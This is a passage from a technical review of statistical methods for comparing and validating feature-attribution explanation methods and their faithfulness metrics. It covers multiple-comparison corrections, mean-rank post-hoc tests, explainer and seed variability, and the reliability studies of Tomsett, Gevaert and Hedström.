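Even after correction, the tests find significant differences slightly too easily, for two reasons. First, they compare every method with whichever one did best on the test images. A table of eleven methods therefore has ten comparisons per metric, but any of the 55 possible pairs could have been among them. Second, the correction treats each metric separately, so the chance of a false positive somewhere in the table is more than 5 per cent. Neither is likely to matter for a difference as large as the one between 0.711 and 0.644.

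The more important limit is the number of networks. Although the lead in localisation also appeared on a second dataset and on two convolutional networks, the study used only one trained copy of each network, so the confidence intervals don't measure how the results would vary with retraining.

### Comparing methods across several networks or datasets

To generalise over networks or datasets, an evaluator can average over the inputs first and treat each network or dataset as one observation. The Friedman test then ranks the methods within each of n networks and tests whether their mean ranks differ by more than chance would produce. With m methods, the statistic is

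S = 12n / (m(m + 1)) × Σ (mean rank − (m + 1)/2)², summed over the methods

A large S shows that at least one method differs from the others. A follow-up, or post-hoc, test has to establish which. The Nemenyi test, the usual choice, treats two methods as different if their mean ranks are further apart than

Critical difference = q × √( m(m + 1) / (6n) )

where q depends on the number of methods and the significance level.

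*Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) applies both tests to eleven attribution methods on eight image networks. It leaves out two methods for transformers because the Friedman test requires a score for every method on every network. One of its five metrics had a p-value of 0.011, which rose to 0.055 after a Bonferroni correction for the five tests. Another metric, FC (apparently Faithfulness Correlation), had a p-value of 0.57, and the paper concludes that it behaves as noise. Eight networks are too few to support that conclusion, since a test with so little data can easily miss real differences.

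The critical difference was 5.34, more than half the distance between first and eleventh place. Reducing it to 2 would take about 57 networks. The paper identifies adding networks as the main way to extend the benchmark.

#### The objection to mean ranks

Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015), in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, argue against this kind of post-hoc test because its result for A and B depends on which other methods are in the comparison. They illustrate this with five classifiers on 20 datasets:

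| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on each of the first ten datasets | 50 | 80 | 55 | 60 | 65 |
| Accuracy on each of the last ten datasets | 80 | 50 | 45 | 85 | 90 |
| Mean rank (1 is best) | 4.0 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |

A and B each win on ten datasets by the same margin, so every direct comparison between them gives p = 1. But their mean ranks differ by 1.5, which exceeds the critical difference of about 1.4, so B is significantly better under the mean-rank test. This difference comes entirely from C, D and E, which all rank between A and B on the first ten datasets but not on any of the last ten. Without them, A and B would have the same mean rank.

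Including other methods in a comparison can also hide a real difference between two of them. In a simulation by Benavoli and colleagues, the sign test detected the difference between two classifiers 94 per cent of the time. After they added three much better classifiers, the mean-ranks test detected it less than 5 per cent of the time. The added classifiers did not change the order of the first two, but the critical difference grows with the number of methods.

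The problem also occurs with real results. Benavoli and colleagues compared two versions of naive Bayes, a simple classifier, on 54 datasets, each time including two of five other classifiers in the comparison. The difference between the two versions was significant with seven of the ten possible pairs of other classifiers. The Wilcoxon test, by contrast, gave p = 0.0002 every time, because it uses only the scores of the two methods being compared.

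This problem can arise when researchers include several weaker variants of their own method in the comparison, as they often do in papers on explanation methods. Whenever the new method beats an established rival, the variants may also beat the rival and push it several places down the ranking. When the rival wins, the new method is only one place behind.

Benavoli and colleagues recommend comparing each pair of methods with the Wilcoxon or sign test and applying Holm's or a similar correction. This is sound advice, but it needs enough networks. With eight, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/256, or 0.008. Eleven methods make 55 pairs, and the correction then requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.0009, so no pair could be significant even if one method won on all eight networks. Testing all 55 pairs would take at least twelve networks. An evaluator with only eight can still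 test one or two comparisons chosen in advance.

### SHAP on sparse-autoencoder features

In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) report that few results remained significant after correction. They trained small classifiers to predict a sentence's sentiment from GPT-2's sparse-autoencoder features, and scored each feature's importance with SHAP, integrated gradients and other methods. They then switched features off or strengthened them, and measured how much this changed GPT-2's tendency to predict "wonderful" rather than "awful". A faithful method should give high scores to the features with large effects.

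Xie and Al-Moubayed's uncorrected tables contain more than 30 tests of this relationship, two of which had p-values below 0.05. If none of the relationships existed, 30 tests would still produce 1.5 false positives on average. A paper that reported only those two results would have looked convincing, and they rightly base their conclusions on corrected results.

The count alone does not rule out a real effect, because it ignores how small the p-values are. An appendix reports a p-value of 0.0001 for features to which SHAP had given high positive scores. If this was one of the two, it would remain significant after Holm's correction over 30 tests, which requires the smallest p-value to be below about 0.0017.

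Most of these tests also used only 20 features. If the true correlation between importance scores and effects is about 0.26, a test on 20 features will detect it roughly one time in five, while a test on all 116 features in Xie and Al-Moubayed's selection would detect it about four times in five. When they ran the larger test, SHAP's scores had a correlation of 0.26 with the size of the effects for one classifier and 0.28 for the other. Both correlations remained significant after correction, but SHAP's scores did not predict the direction of the effects.

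They also drew ten different sets of 20 features. None of the 150 tests was significant after correction, but for the first classifier, SHAP's correlation with the size of the effects averaged 0.26 over the ten sets, the same as with all 116 features. The lack of significance is therefore due at least as much to the small samples as to the methods.

#### A small p-value from an unfair comparison

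The same study compares local SHAP scores, which describe a feature's importance in one sentence, with global scores, which average over many sentences. For each of 100 sentences, Xie and Al-Moubayed correlated each kind of score with the size of the features' effects, then applied a Wilcoxon test to the paired correlations.

| Classifier | Features included | Average advantage of local scores | p-value |
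|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | All candidates | +0.682 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| Linear | Only those active in the sentence | −0.083 | 0.07 |
| Small neural network | All candidates | +0.568 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| Small neural network | Only those active in the sentence | −0.295 | 1 × 10⁻⁸ |

Local scores appear far better than global scores when all candidates are included, largely because local scores reflect which features are active. Many features with high global scores are inactive in any given sentence, and switching off an inactive feature has no effect. Among active features, the advantage of local scores disappears for one classifier and reverses for the other. No correction for multiple comparisons could have revealed this, because the difference was real and only its interpretation was wrong.

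### Noise from the explainer

Explanation methods that rely on random sampling can rank features differently each time they run on the same input. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2024) provides tests for how much of a ranking to trust, where the correct ranking is the one that unlimited sampling would produce. One test finds a number K such that the order of the top K features is correct with a chosen probability, such as 95 per cent. Another takes a K chosen in advance and checks whether the top K features are the correct set, in any order.

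The guarantees assume that the estimated scores are independent, unbiased and approximately normal, with known variances. SHAP values estimated from separate samples for each feature roughly meet these conditions. In the simplest case, when only the next feature in the ranking is close, the number of samples that each of the two features needs is about

n = (z / gap between the two scores)² × (sum of the two sampling variances)

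where z is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence. In the film review from the start of the report, "acting" scored 0.14 and "but" scored 0.09. If a single sampled contribution has a standard deviation of 0.2 for both words, separating them takes (1.96/0.05)² × 0.08, or about 123 samples each. Half the gap would require four times as many.

Goldwasser and Hooker ran SHAP 50 times on each of 30 inputs from five datasets. The errors in their tests never exceeded the chosen limit. However, for more than a quarter of the inputs from a dataset of German credit applicants, they could not verify even the most important feature at 95 per cent confidence. A lender who told these applicants the main reason for a refusal might have given a different reason after running SHAP again.

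If a user keeps adding samples and retesting until a ranking passes, the error rate rises. Goldwasser and Hooker therefore either use a sequential test that remains valid whenever the user stops or draw fresh samples after each failure. An evaluator who adds images until a favoured method wins needs the same precaution.

#### Measuring the overlap between runs

Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, measure how far a ranking would survive a single new run. They run an explainer 50 times on the same input, which gives each feature a distribution of scores, and calculate the distance between two features' distributions:

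Distance = 1 − (area under both curves) / (area under either curve)

The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. An explanation is k-stable if k is the largest number of top features whose distributions are all at least 0.9 apart. For two normal distributions with the same spread, a distance of 0.9 requires the means to differ by about 2.7 standard deviations.

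Extra samples help under Goldwasser and Hooker's tests because they make the estimates more precise. Here the explainer's settings are fixed, so extra runs give a more precise estimate of the overlap but do not reduce it.

Conti and colleagues compared SHAP and LIME on 50 inputs from each of four datasets. On two of the datasets, SHAP's scores were almost identical in every run, so it was always more stable than LIME. On a heart-disease dataset with a random forest, SHAP was at least as stable as LIME on 74 per cent of inputs, and LIME was at least as stable as SHAP on 36 per cent. Both figures include ties. Without them, SHAP was more stable on 32 inputs and LIME on 13, and a sign test on these gives p = 0.007.

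That is good evidence that SHAP was more repeatable on this model, but not that it was more accurate. As Conti and colleagues point out, a method that always returned the same arbitrary numbers would be perfectly stable.

### Training seeds

Retraining the model can also change an explanation. In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) trained ten copies each of BERT and the newer language model ModernBERT, with different random seeds. Their artificial tasks had random labels, so no word or position was useful for prediction. They recorded where in each text the highest-scoring token appeared, and compared the distributions of these positions between seeds on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).

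The distance between two copies averaged 0.26 for BERT and 0.21 for ModernBERT. To test whether sampling noise could explain this, Kamp and colleagues simulated sets of ten models with randomly placed top tokens. The real distances were significantly larger than the simulated ones for every combination of model, method and dataset. Someone with only one trained copy might therefore attribute a preference for early words to the explanation method when it comes partly from that copy's seed.

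These models had learned nothing useful, so their explanations may vary more than usual. The distances were only 0.03 to 0.15 on a task of recognising causal statements, which the models had learned almost perfectly. They were lower partly because the measure was coarser, using three sentence positions instead of twenty word positions.

The choice of model also changed which explanation method looked worse. The next table gives the position bias on texts made of punctuation marks, pooled over the ten seeds, where 0 means that the top tokens were spread evenly:

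| Method | BERT | ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| Partition SHAP (a faster version of SHAP) | 0.23 | 0.10 |

The gradient was more biased than SHAP on BERT but less biased on ModernBERT. Testing BERT alone, with any number of seeds or texts, would not have revealed this.

Kamp and colleagues did not run significance tests on all their comparisons. They report that position preferences were more consistent between seeds for ModernBERT in 12 of 18 cases. A sign test on this result gives p = 0.24, which overstates the evidence for a difference because six explanation methods were applied to the same trained models, so the 18 cases are not independent. To compare two explanation methods across seeds, an evaluator could average each method's scores over the inputs for each trained copy and run a paired test on the ten differences.

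### Effect size and the number of inputs

The problem of trivial but significant differences, mentioned at the start of the report, also affects comparisons between methods. Suppose method A's comprehensiveness is 0.002 higher than method B's on average, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.20:

| Inputs | 95% confidence interval for the difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −0.037 to 0.041 | 0.92 |
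| 10,000 | −0.002 to 0.006 | 0.32 |
| 50,000 | 0.0002 to 0.0038 | 0.03 |

In the last row, A is statistically significantly better, but if the differences follow a normal distribution, it scores higher on only 50.4 per cent of inputs, which would make no practical difference to a user. The first row does not show that the methods are equally good, since A could be ahead by 0.04.

The tests in *Playing the Network Backward* also show that a larger lead isn't always more significant. A lead of 0.008 on ResNet-50 was significant, but a lead of 0.013 on another metric and network was not. Readers deciding whether to switch methods still have to judge whether placing 0.008 more of the attribution on the object is worthwhile, because statistical tests don't measure that.

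Evaluators should therefore decide before the experiment what difference would matter, and choose the number of inputs to match. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference at the 0.05 level, a paired comparison needs about

n = 7.85 × (standard deviation of the differences / smallest difference that matters)²

With a standard deviation of 0.20 and a smallest useful difference of 0.02, the test requires 785 inputs. If the method is compared with ten others, the strictest of Holm's thresholds is 0.005, and the number rises to about 1,330. A small pilot on validation data can provide an estimate of the standard deviation.

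The same formula applies to trained models. In the invented example with a standard deviation of 0.03 between networks, an evaluator needs about 18 networks to detect one method's average advantage of 0.02 across newly trained networks, or about 20 after allowing for the small sample, even with unlimited images for each.

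## How reliable the metrics themselves are

A significance test can show that one explanation method scores higher than another, but not that the score measures faithfulness. Psychologists have a similar problem because they cannot check a test result against a direct observation of intelligence or anxiety. Researchers in psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement, therefore assess both a test's reliability, which is the consistency of its results, and its validity, which is whether it measures what it is supposed to measure.

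A metric can be reliable without being valid. Suppose someone scored heatmaps by their compressed file size. The scores would be perfectly repeatable, and smooth Grad-CAM maps would produce smaller files than speckled gradient maps for nearly every photograph. A Wilcoxon test would give a tiny p-value, but the difference would reflect how smooth the maps are rather than how faithfully they explain the model.

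Averaging over more inputs reduces a metric's errors if they vary independently from one input to the next. If the errors come from a setting that applies to every input, such as the value used to replace removed features, averaging makes the result more precise but does not correct it.

### Images as raters

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, adapted the psychometric approach to explanations. In their analogy, the explanation methods are a set of tests taken by the network, the metric is the scoring rule, and each image is a different examiner. This gives several kinds of reliability:

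| Kind | Question | Statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Inter-rater | Is the order of the methods the same on every image? | Krippendorff's alpha |
| Inter-method | Do the methods score well and badly on the same images? | Rank correlation |
| Internal consistency | Do different metrics agree about one method's explanations? | Rank correlation |
| Test–retest | Does the metric give the same score when run again? | Not measured |

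They left out the last kind because their model and explanation methods always give the same output for the same input. But a metric that uses random numbers, for instance to fill in removed pixels, can still vary between runs.

Krippendorff's alpha compares the observed disagreement between raters with the disagreement expected by chance:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

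Suppose that a metric ranks three methods on three images as follows:

| | Method A | Method B | Method C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Image 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Image 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The observed disagreement is the average squared difference between two images' ranks for the same method. Method A has ranks 1, 1 and 2, so the squared differences for its three pairs are 0, 1 and 1, which sum to 2. B's also sum to 2, and C's sum to 0. The average over all nine pairs is 4/9, or 0.44. The expected disagreement is the average squared difference between any two of the nine ranks in the table, regardless of method, which is 1.5. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.44/1.5 = 0.70. If the order on image 3 were reversed, alpha would be −0.19.

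Alpha also depends on which methods are compared. Adding an edge detector that came fourth on every image would raise alpha from 0.70 to 0.88, although the metric would rank A, B and C no more consistently than before.

### The CIFAR-10 experiment

Tomsett and colleagues trained one convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and used all 10,000 test images. They compared four methods: the size of the gradient, input × gradient, deep Taylor decomposition (a relative of layer-wise relevance propagation) and DeepSHAP (a version of SHAP for neural networks). They used a Sobel edge detector as a control.

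One metric, AOPC, was computed by removing either the most or the least relevant pixels first. When the least relevant pixels are removed first, a small drop in the model's output indicates a good explanation. The other metric, "faithfulness", was computed by removing pixels one at a time and correlating each pixel's attribution with the resulting drop. Removed pixels were set to either the dataset's mean colour or a random colour.

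These are the alphas, first for the four real methods alone and then with the edge detector included:

| Metric | Mean colour | Random colour | Mean colour, with edge detector | Random colour, with edge detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| AOPC, 20 most relevant pixels | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| AOPC, 100 most relevant pixels | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
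| AOPC, 100 least relevant pixels | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.28 |

Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable, and all of these are well below that. As in the small example, most values are higher when the edge detector is included, which the metrics ranked more consistently than the real methods.

#### What a low alpha implies

Tomsett and colleagues conclude that average scores do not reliably predict how methods will compare on future images. This is true for a single future image. When alpha is calculated over many images, it is roughly the average rank correlation between the rankings on two of them, so a value of 0.13 means that the ranking on one image is a weak predictor of the ranking on the next.

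Averages over many images are another matter. The Spearman–Brown formula from psychometrics gives the reliability of an average over N raters:

Reliability of the average = Nα / (1 + (N − 1)α)

With an alpha of 0.13 and 100 images, the average ranks have a reliability of 0.94, so another 100 images would probably produce nearly the same average ranks. A low alpha is therefore a serious problem for a doctor who has to trust one heatmap, but much less serious for a researcher comparing methods over a dataset.

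A low alpha also does not prove that the metric is at fault. Examiners who assess the same person should agree, but even a perfect metric could rank explanation methods differently from image to image, because one method may be more faithful on pictures of frogs and another on pictures of ships.

#### Disagreements that more images cannot fix

The choice of colour also changed the average ranking. Input × gradient had the best AOPC with the mean colour, and DeepSHAP had the best with random colours. The confidence intervals were so narrow that they were barely visible on the plots, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the change.

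Removing the least relevant pixels first reversed the ranking. The edge detector, which does not use the model, and deep Taylor decomposition now scored best, and input × gradient scored worst. Tomsett and colleagues suggest that removing pixels in this order favours maps that resemble edge detection, because such maps give low relevance to large blocks of flat colour, and replacing those blocks with the mean colour removes little information.

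They also correlated the metrics' scores across images, separately for each method. The correlation between faithfulness and AOPC for the most relevant pixels ranged from 0.00 for DeepSHAP to 0.34 for the gradient. The correlation between AOPC scores for the two removal orders was as high as 0.77, for DeepSHAP. Because a high score is good in one order and bad in the other, images where DeepSHAP looked good in one order tended to be images where it looked bad in the other. A likely reason is that removing almost any pixels from some images lowers the model's output.

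The same fragility could raise inter-method reliability, which was highest for AOPC with the most relevant pixels removed first (0.47 to 0.67, compared with 0.13 to 0.18 for faithfulness). If all the methods score well on the same images, those images may simply be easy to disrupt.

Tomsett and colleagues present their results from one model and one task as an illustration, and recommend that users repeat the checks on their own models and tasks.

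### More metrics and datasets

Gevaert and colleagues extended the analysis to 13 metrics in their previously described study of 14 attribution methods and eight datasets. Alpha was usually highest on the simplest images, MNIST and FashionMNIST, but did not fall steadily as images became larger. The Insertion metric had low alpha on almost all datasets. No group of metrics was the most consistent on every dataset.

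Results did not transfer well between datasets either. DeepSHAP averages the results of DeepLIFT over several reference images, which takes more computation. DeepSHAP beat DeepLIFT on 60 to 80 per cent of ImageNet images by most metrics, but on MNIST, DeepLIFT won on a majority of images by almost every metric. Rankings transferred better in LATEC, the benchmark that combined 20 metrics.

Gevaert and colleagues also compared versions of the same metric that fill removed pixels in different ways. On ImageNet, deletion scores from a constant fill correlated at 0.87 with those from blurring and at 0.85 with those from random values. They conclude that such versions are largely redundant and that researchers should choose one in advance.

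This is compatible with the finding by Picard and colleagues that the deletion ranking depends heavily on the fill, because Gevaert and colleagues calculated the correlation over images for each method and then averaged over methods. If a new fill added 0.1 to every score of one method, that method's correlation would still be 1, but the method might move from first place to last. A high correlation of this kind therefore does not show that the choice of fill is harmless.

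They found strong negative correlations between the two removal orders and suggest running only one to save computation. A good deletion score is low in the first order and high in the second, so if they correlated the raw scores, a negative correlation means the orders agree. In the CIFAR-10 experiment by Tomsett and colleagues, the orders contradicted each other. An evaluator who runs only one order cannot tell whether the two agree.

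#### Repeating the same measurement

Sensitivity-n, which resembles Faithfulness Correlation, uses 100 random groups of pixels, so its test–retest reliability matters. Gevaert and colleagues ran it 100 times on each of 256 images and compared the size of the average score with the variation between runs. They did the same for a new version that removes random groups of segments (patches of similar pixels). The new version was less noisy, especially on large images, where 100 groups of pixels cover a tiny fraction of the possible combinations.

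They recommend choosing metrics through a small pilot study. In their ImageNet example, they ran every metric on 64 images and discarded the metrics with an alpha below 0.3. They then dropped metrics that correlated strongly with others and used the rest for the full comparison. This removes noisy and duplicate metrics, but it would keep the file-size metric from the start of this section, because that metric is consistent and unlike the others.

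### Which metrics duplicate each other

In *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*, Stassin, Englebert and colleagues looked for duplicates among 14 metrics from Quantus. They applied the metrics to nine explanation methods and three dummy methods (random values, a Sobel filter and a bright spot in the centre of the image), using 2,000 images each from ImageNet and CIFAR-10.

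They averaged each method's scores over the images, then used Kendall's rank correlation to compare how two metrics ordered the 12 methods. They called two metrics potentially redundant if their correlation was above 0.9. Twelve methods make 66 pairs, so without ties, two such metrics can order at most three pairs of methods differently.

| Metrics | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ImageNet, VGG-16 | CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 |
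|---|---|---|---|
| Sparseness and Complexity | 0.97 | 1.0 | 0.94 |
| Max-Sensitivity and Avg-Sensitivity | 0.91 | 1.0 | 0.88 |

Both results make sense. Sparseness and Complexity are different measures of how concentrated an attribution is. Max-Sensitivity and Avg-Sensitivity measure the largest and the average change in an explanation when the input changes slightly. Averaging all four in a benchmark would count each property twice.

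None of these duplicates was a pair of faithfulness metrics. Agreement would be most reassuring for faithfulness, since metrics that measure the same property well should rank the methods in nearly the same order.

Stassin and colleagues also used the dummies to check the metrics' rankings, and report that this exposed limitations. Where a dummy should rank depends on the property being measured. Random values should rank near the bottom for faithfulness, but the central spot should get a perfect score for robustness, because it is the same for every image and so cannot change when the input does.

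### Attempts to raise alpha

#### Training the model differently

Gomez and Mouchère (2023), in *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification*, suspected that rankings vary so much because networks behave erratically on images with missing parts. They therefore changed how the network was trained, in three ways:

- They added images with masked or blurred regions, like those the metrics produce.
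- They added adversarial images, which contain small changes designed to mislead the network.
- They used focal loss, a training objective that puts less weight on easy examples and so discourages overconfidence.

They tried every combination of three changes (masked images, focal loss and adversarial images) on five image datasets and calculated alpha for 12 explanation methods under eight metrics. On average, all three together raised alpha by 0.08, masked images with focal loss raised it by 0.07, and adversarial images alone lowered it by 0.01. The effect also varied between metrics. On a dataset of cars, masked images with focal loss raised alpha from 0.07 to 0.36 for one metric and lowered it from 0.61 to 0.50 for another.

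Their significance tests make the changes look more certain than they are. They resampled the images 5,000 times, calculated alpha for each sample, and compared the two sets of 5,000 alphas with an ordinary test. The test treats the resamples as independent experiments, so with enough resamples almost any difference becomes significant. A bootstrap confidence interval for the difference in alpha would have avoided this.

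In one example, the share of bird photographs on which RISE ranked first among four methods rose from about 60 to more than 80 per cent. A clearer winner can be identified from fewer images. But, as with ROAR, the benchmark then no longer describes the original model. On the bird dataset, combining masked images and focal loss lowered accuracy from 76.6 to 73.9 per cent. Researchers comparing methods in general might accept these changes to the model, but a hospital checking the explanations of its existing classifier cannot.

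#### Classification metrics

Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, obtained much higher alphas from a different kind of metric. They arrange four photographs in a square, two from a target class such as "tabby" and two from other classes, and explain the network's score for the target. Positive attribution on the tabby photographs counts as true positive, and on the others as false positive. Negative attribution on the tabby photographs counts as false negative, and on the others as true negative. The usual measures for classifiers then apply:

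| Total attribution | True positive | False positive | False negative | True negative | Precision | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented explanation | 6 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| The same without negative values | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Precision is the share of positive attribution that falls on the target class. Sensitivity is the share of attribution on the target photographs that is positive, and specificity is the share of attribution on the other photographs that is negative.

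For a ResNet-50, the alpha for precision was 0.88 on squares of cats and sports cars and 0.71 on squares from all ImageNet classes. It was below 0.6 for a smaller network, VGG-11. Among the four methods that can give negative values, most of the other measures were more consistent than precision.

Part of this consistency may come from the format of the explanations. B-cos, a type of network with built-in explanations, produces hardly any negative values. Like the second row of the table, it had a specificity close to zero on every dataset. A method that ranks last on nearly every image for this reason raises alpha, as the edge detector did in the CIFAR-10 experiment, but its rank is weak evidence of whether its explanations are faithful.

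Fresz and colleagues point out other ways these metrics can give misleading results. A method that put all its attribution on one pixel of a target photograph would get a perfect score. If every picture of a class has the same background, a network may rely on that background, and the metrics will not reveal it. A metric must be highly reliable if it is used to choose a method for the next image, but high reliability does not remove these problems.

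### MetaQuantus

Alpha measures only agreement between images. In *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023) also test metrics for two failures: reacting to trivial changes and failing to react to drastic ones. Their framework, MetaQuantus, works in three steps.

1. Change the input or the model's weights. A minor change leaves the predicted class the same, and a disruptive one alters it. For images, the minor change is noise between −0.001 and 0.001, and the disruptive one is noise between 0 and 1. For models, every weight is multiplied by a random number close to 1 or by one that varies widely.
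2. Produce new explanations, score them with the metric, and compare the scores with the original ones.
3. Average four consistency scores into one number between 0 and 1, where higher is better.

| Consistency score | After a minor change | After a disruptive change |
|---|---|---|
| Within a method | Average p-value of a Wilcoxon test between old and new scores | 1 minus the average p-value |
| Between methods | Share of methods that keep their rank | Not used |
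| Direction of the change | Not used | Share of scores that get worse |

In one ImageNet test of Pixel-Flipping, the four scores were 0.515, 1.000, 0.719 and 0.863, which average 0.774. These are the overall ImageNet results, averaged over changes to the input and to the model:

| Family | Metric | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Pixel-Flipping | 0.698 |
| Faithfulness | Faithfulness Correlation | 0.480 |
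| Randomisation | Model Parameter Randomisation | 0.697 |
| Randomisation | Random Logit | 0.604 |
| Complexity | Sparseness | 0.636 |
| Complexity | Complexity | 0.562 |
| Robustness | Local Lipschitz Estimate | 0.615 |
| Robustness | Max-Sensitivity | 0.610 |
| Localisation | Relevance Mass Accuracy | 0.580 |
| Localisation | Pointing Game | 0.537 |

Across four image datasets, the robustness and randomisation families of metrics did best. Localisation metrics often failed to react to disruptive changes; in one test, the Pointing Game's score got worse in only 2.6 per cent of cases. Hedström and colleagues explain that even a poor explanation will often hit an object that fills much of the image.

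#### How to read the scores

The table lacks a control. A metric that returned random numbers would get about 0.5 for each p-value score and keep a third of the ranks (the ImageNet test used three explanation methods), and its scores would get worse half the time. Its overall score would be about 0.46. Faithfulness Correlation is hardly better, at 0.48, though it did much better in Selbæk and Hammer's test on tabular data, which has far fewer features than a photograph.

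Using p-values is also a weakness. When a minor change has no systematic effect on the scores, the p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so it averages about 0.5, and even a very good metric will usually score about 0.5 rather than 1 on the p-value part. With enough images, a tiny but systematic shift also gives a low p-value. The Complexity metric kept every method's rank after minor changes but scored only 0.17 and 0.22 on this part.

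The second failure depends on the debatable assumption that a good metric's scores should react to a disruptive change. MetaQuantus recomputes the explanation after the change, so a faithful explanation method should describe the *changed* model. Input × gradient is exactly right for any linear model, so a perfect faithfulness metric would give it a perfect score before and after the change, and MetaQuantus would count this as a failure to react. Hedström and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can verify how explanations should behave under disruption, and they do not expect perfect scores on the last part. They also say that their tests address reliability and do not settle validity.

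### What validates the validator

Fresz and colleagues describe a regress in which people use explanations to check models, metrics to check explanations, and reliability tests to check metrics. Each level lacks a correct answer to compare with, so adding another level of testing may only repeat the problem.

Because evaluators cannot observe whether an explanation is correct, MetaQuantus bases its test of metrics on whether noise changed the predicted class, which they can observe. The method still relies on an assumption about how a good metric would respond.

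A stronger reply is to create cases in which the evaluator knows which explanation is better, as with the models with known answers described earlier. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) does this for explanations written by language models, by editing the facts a model has stored. If an edit makes a model treat Rome as the capital of France, an explanation of its answer that mentions Rome should be more faithful than one that mentions Paris. The evaluator can count how often a metric gives the more faithful explanation a higher score. This tests validity directly, provided that the edit worked. If the edit changed the model's answer to one question but the model still uses the old fact elsewhere, the supposedly unfaithful explanation might be partly right.

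Such cases stop the regress only for the models and explanations tested. Applying the result to an ordinary model assumes that the metric works the same way there. The contrasting results for Faithfulness Correlation on tables and ImageNet photographs suggest that this assumption can fail, so evaluators need to test a metric with the kind of data, group size and replacement value they intend to use.

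Fresz and colleagues doubt that any explanation of a black-box model, other than the model itself, could be both complete and correct. They conclude that researchers have to work with imperfect methods and state their assumptions openly. This is reasonable, but some assumptions are easier to test than others. An evaluator can check whether an edit changed a model's answers by asking it more questions. It is much harder to check the assumption that a network's response to a photograph with a tenth of its pixels painted grey still shows how it handles the original.
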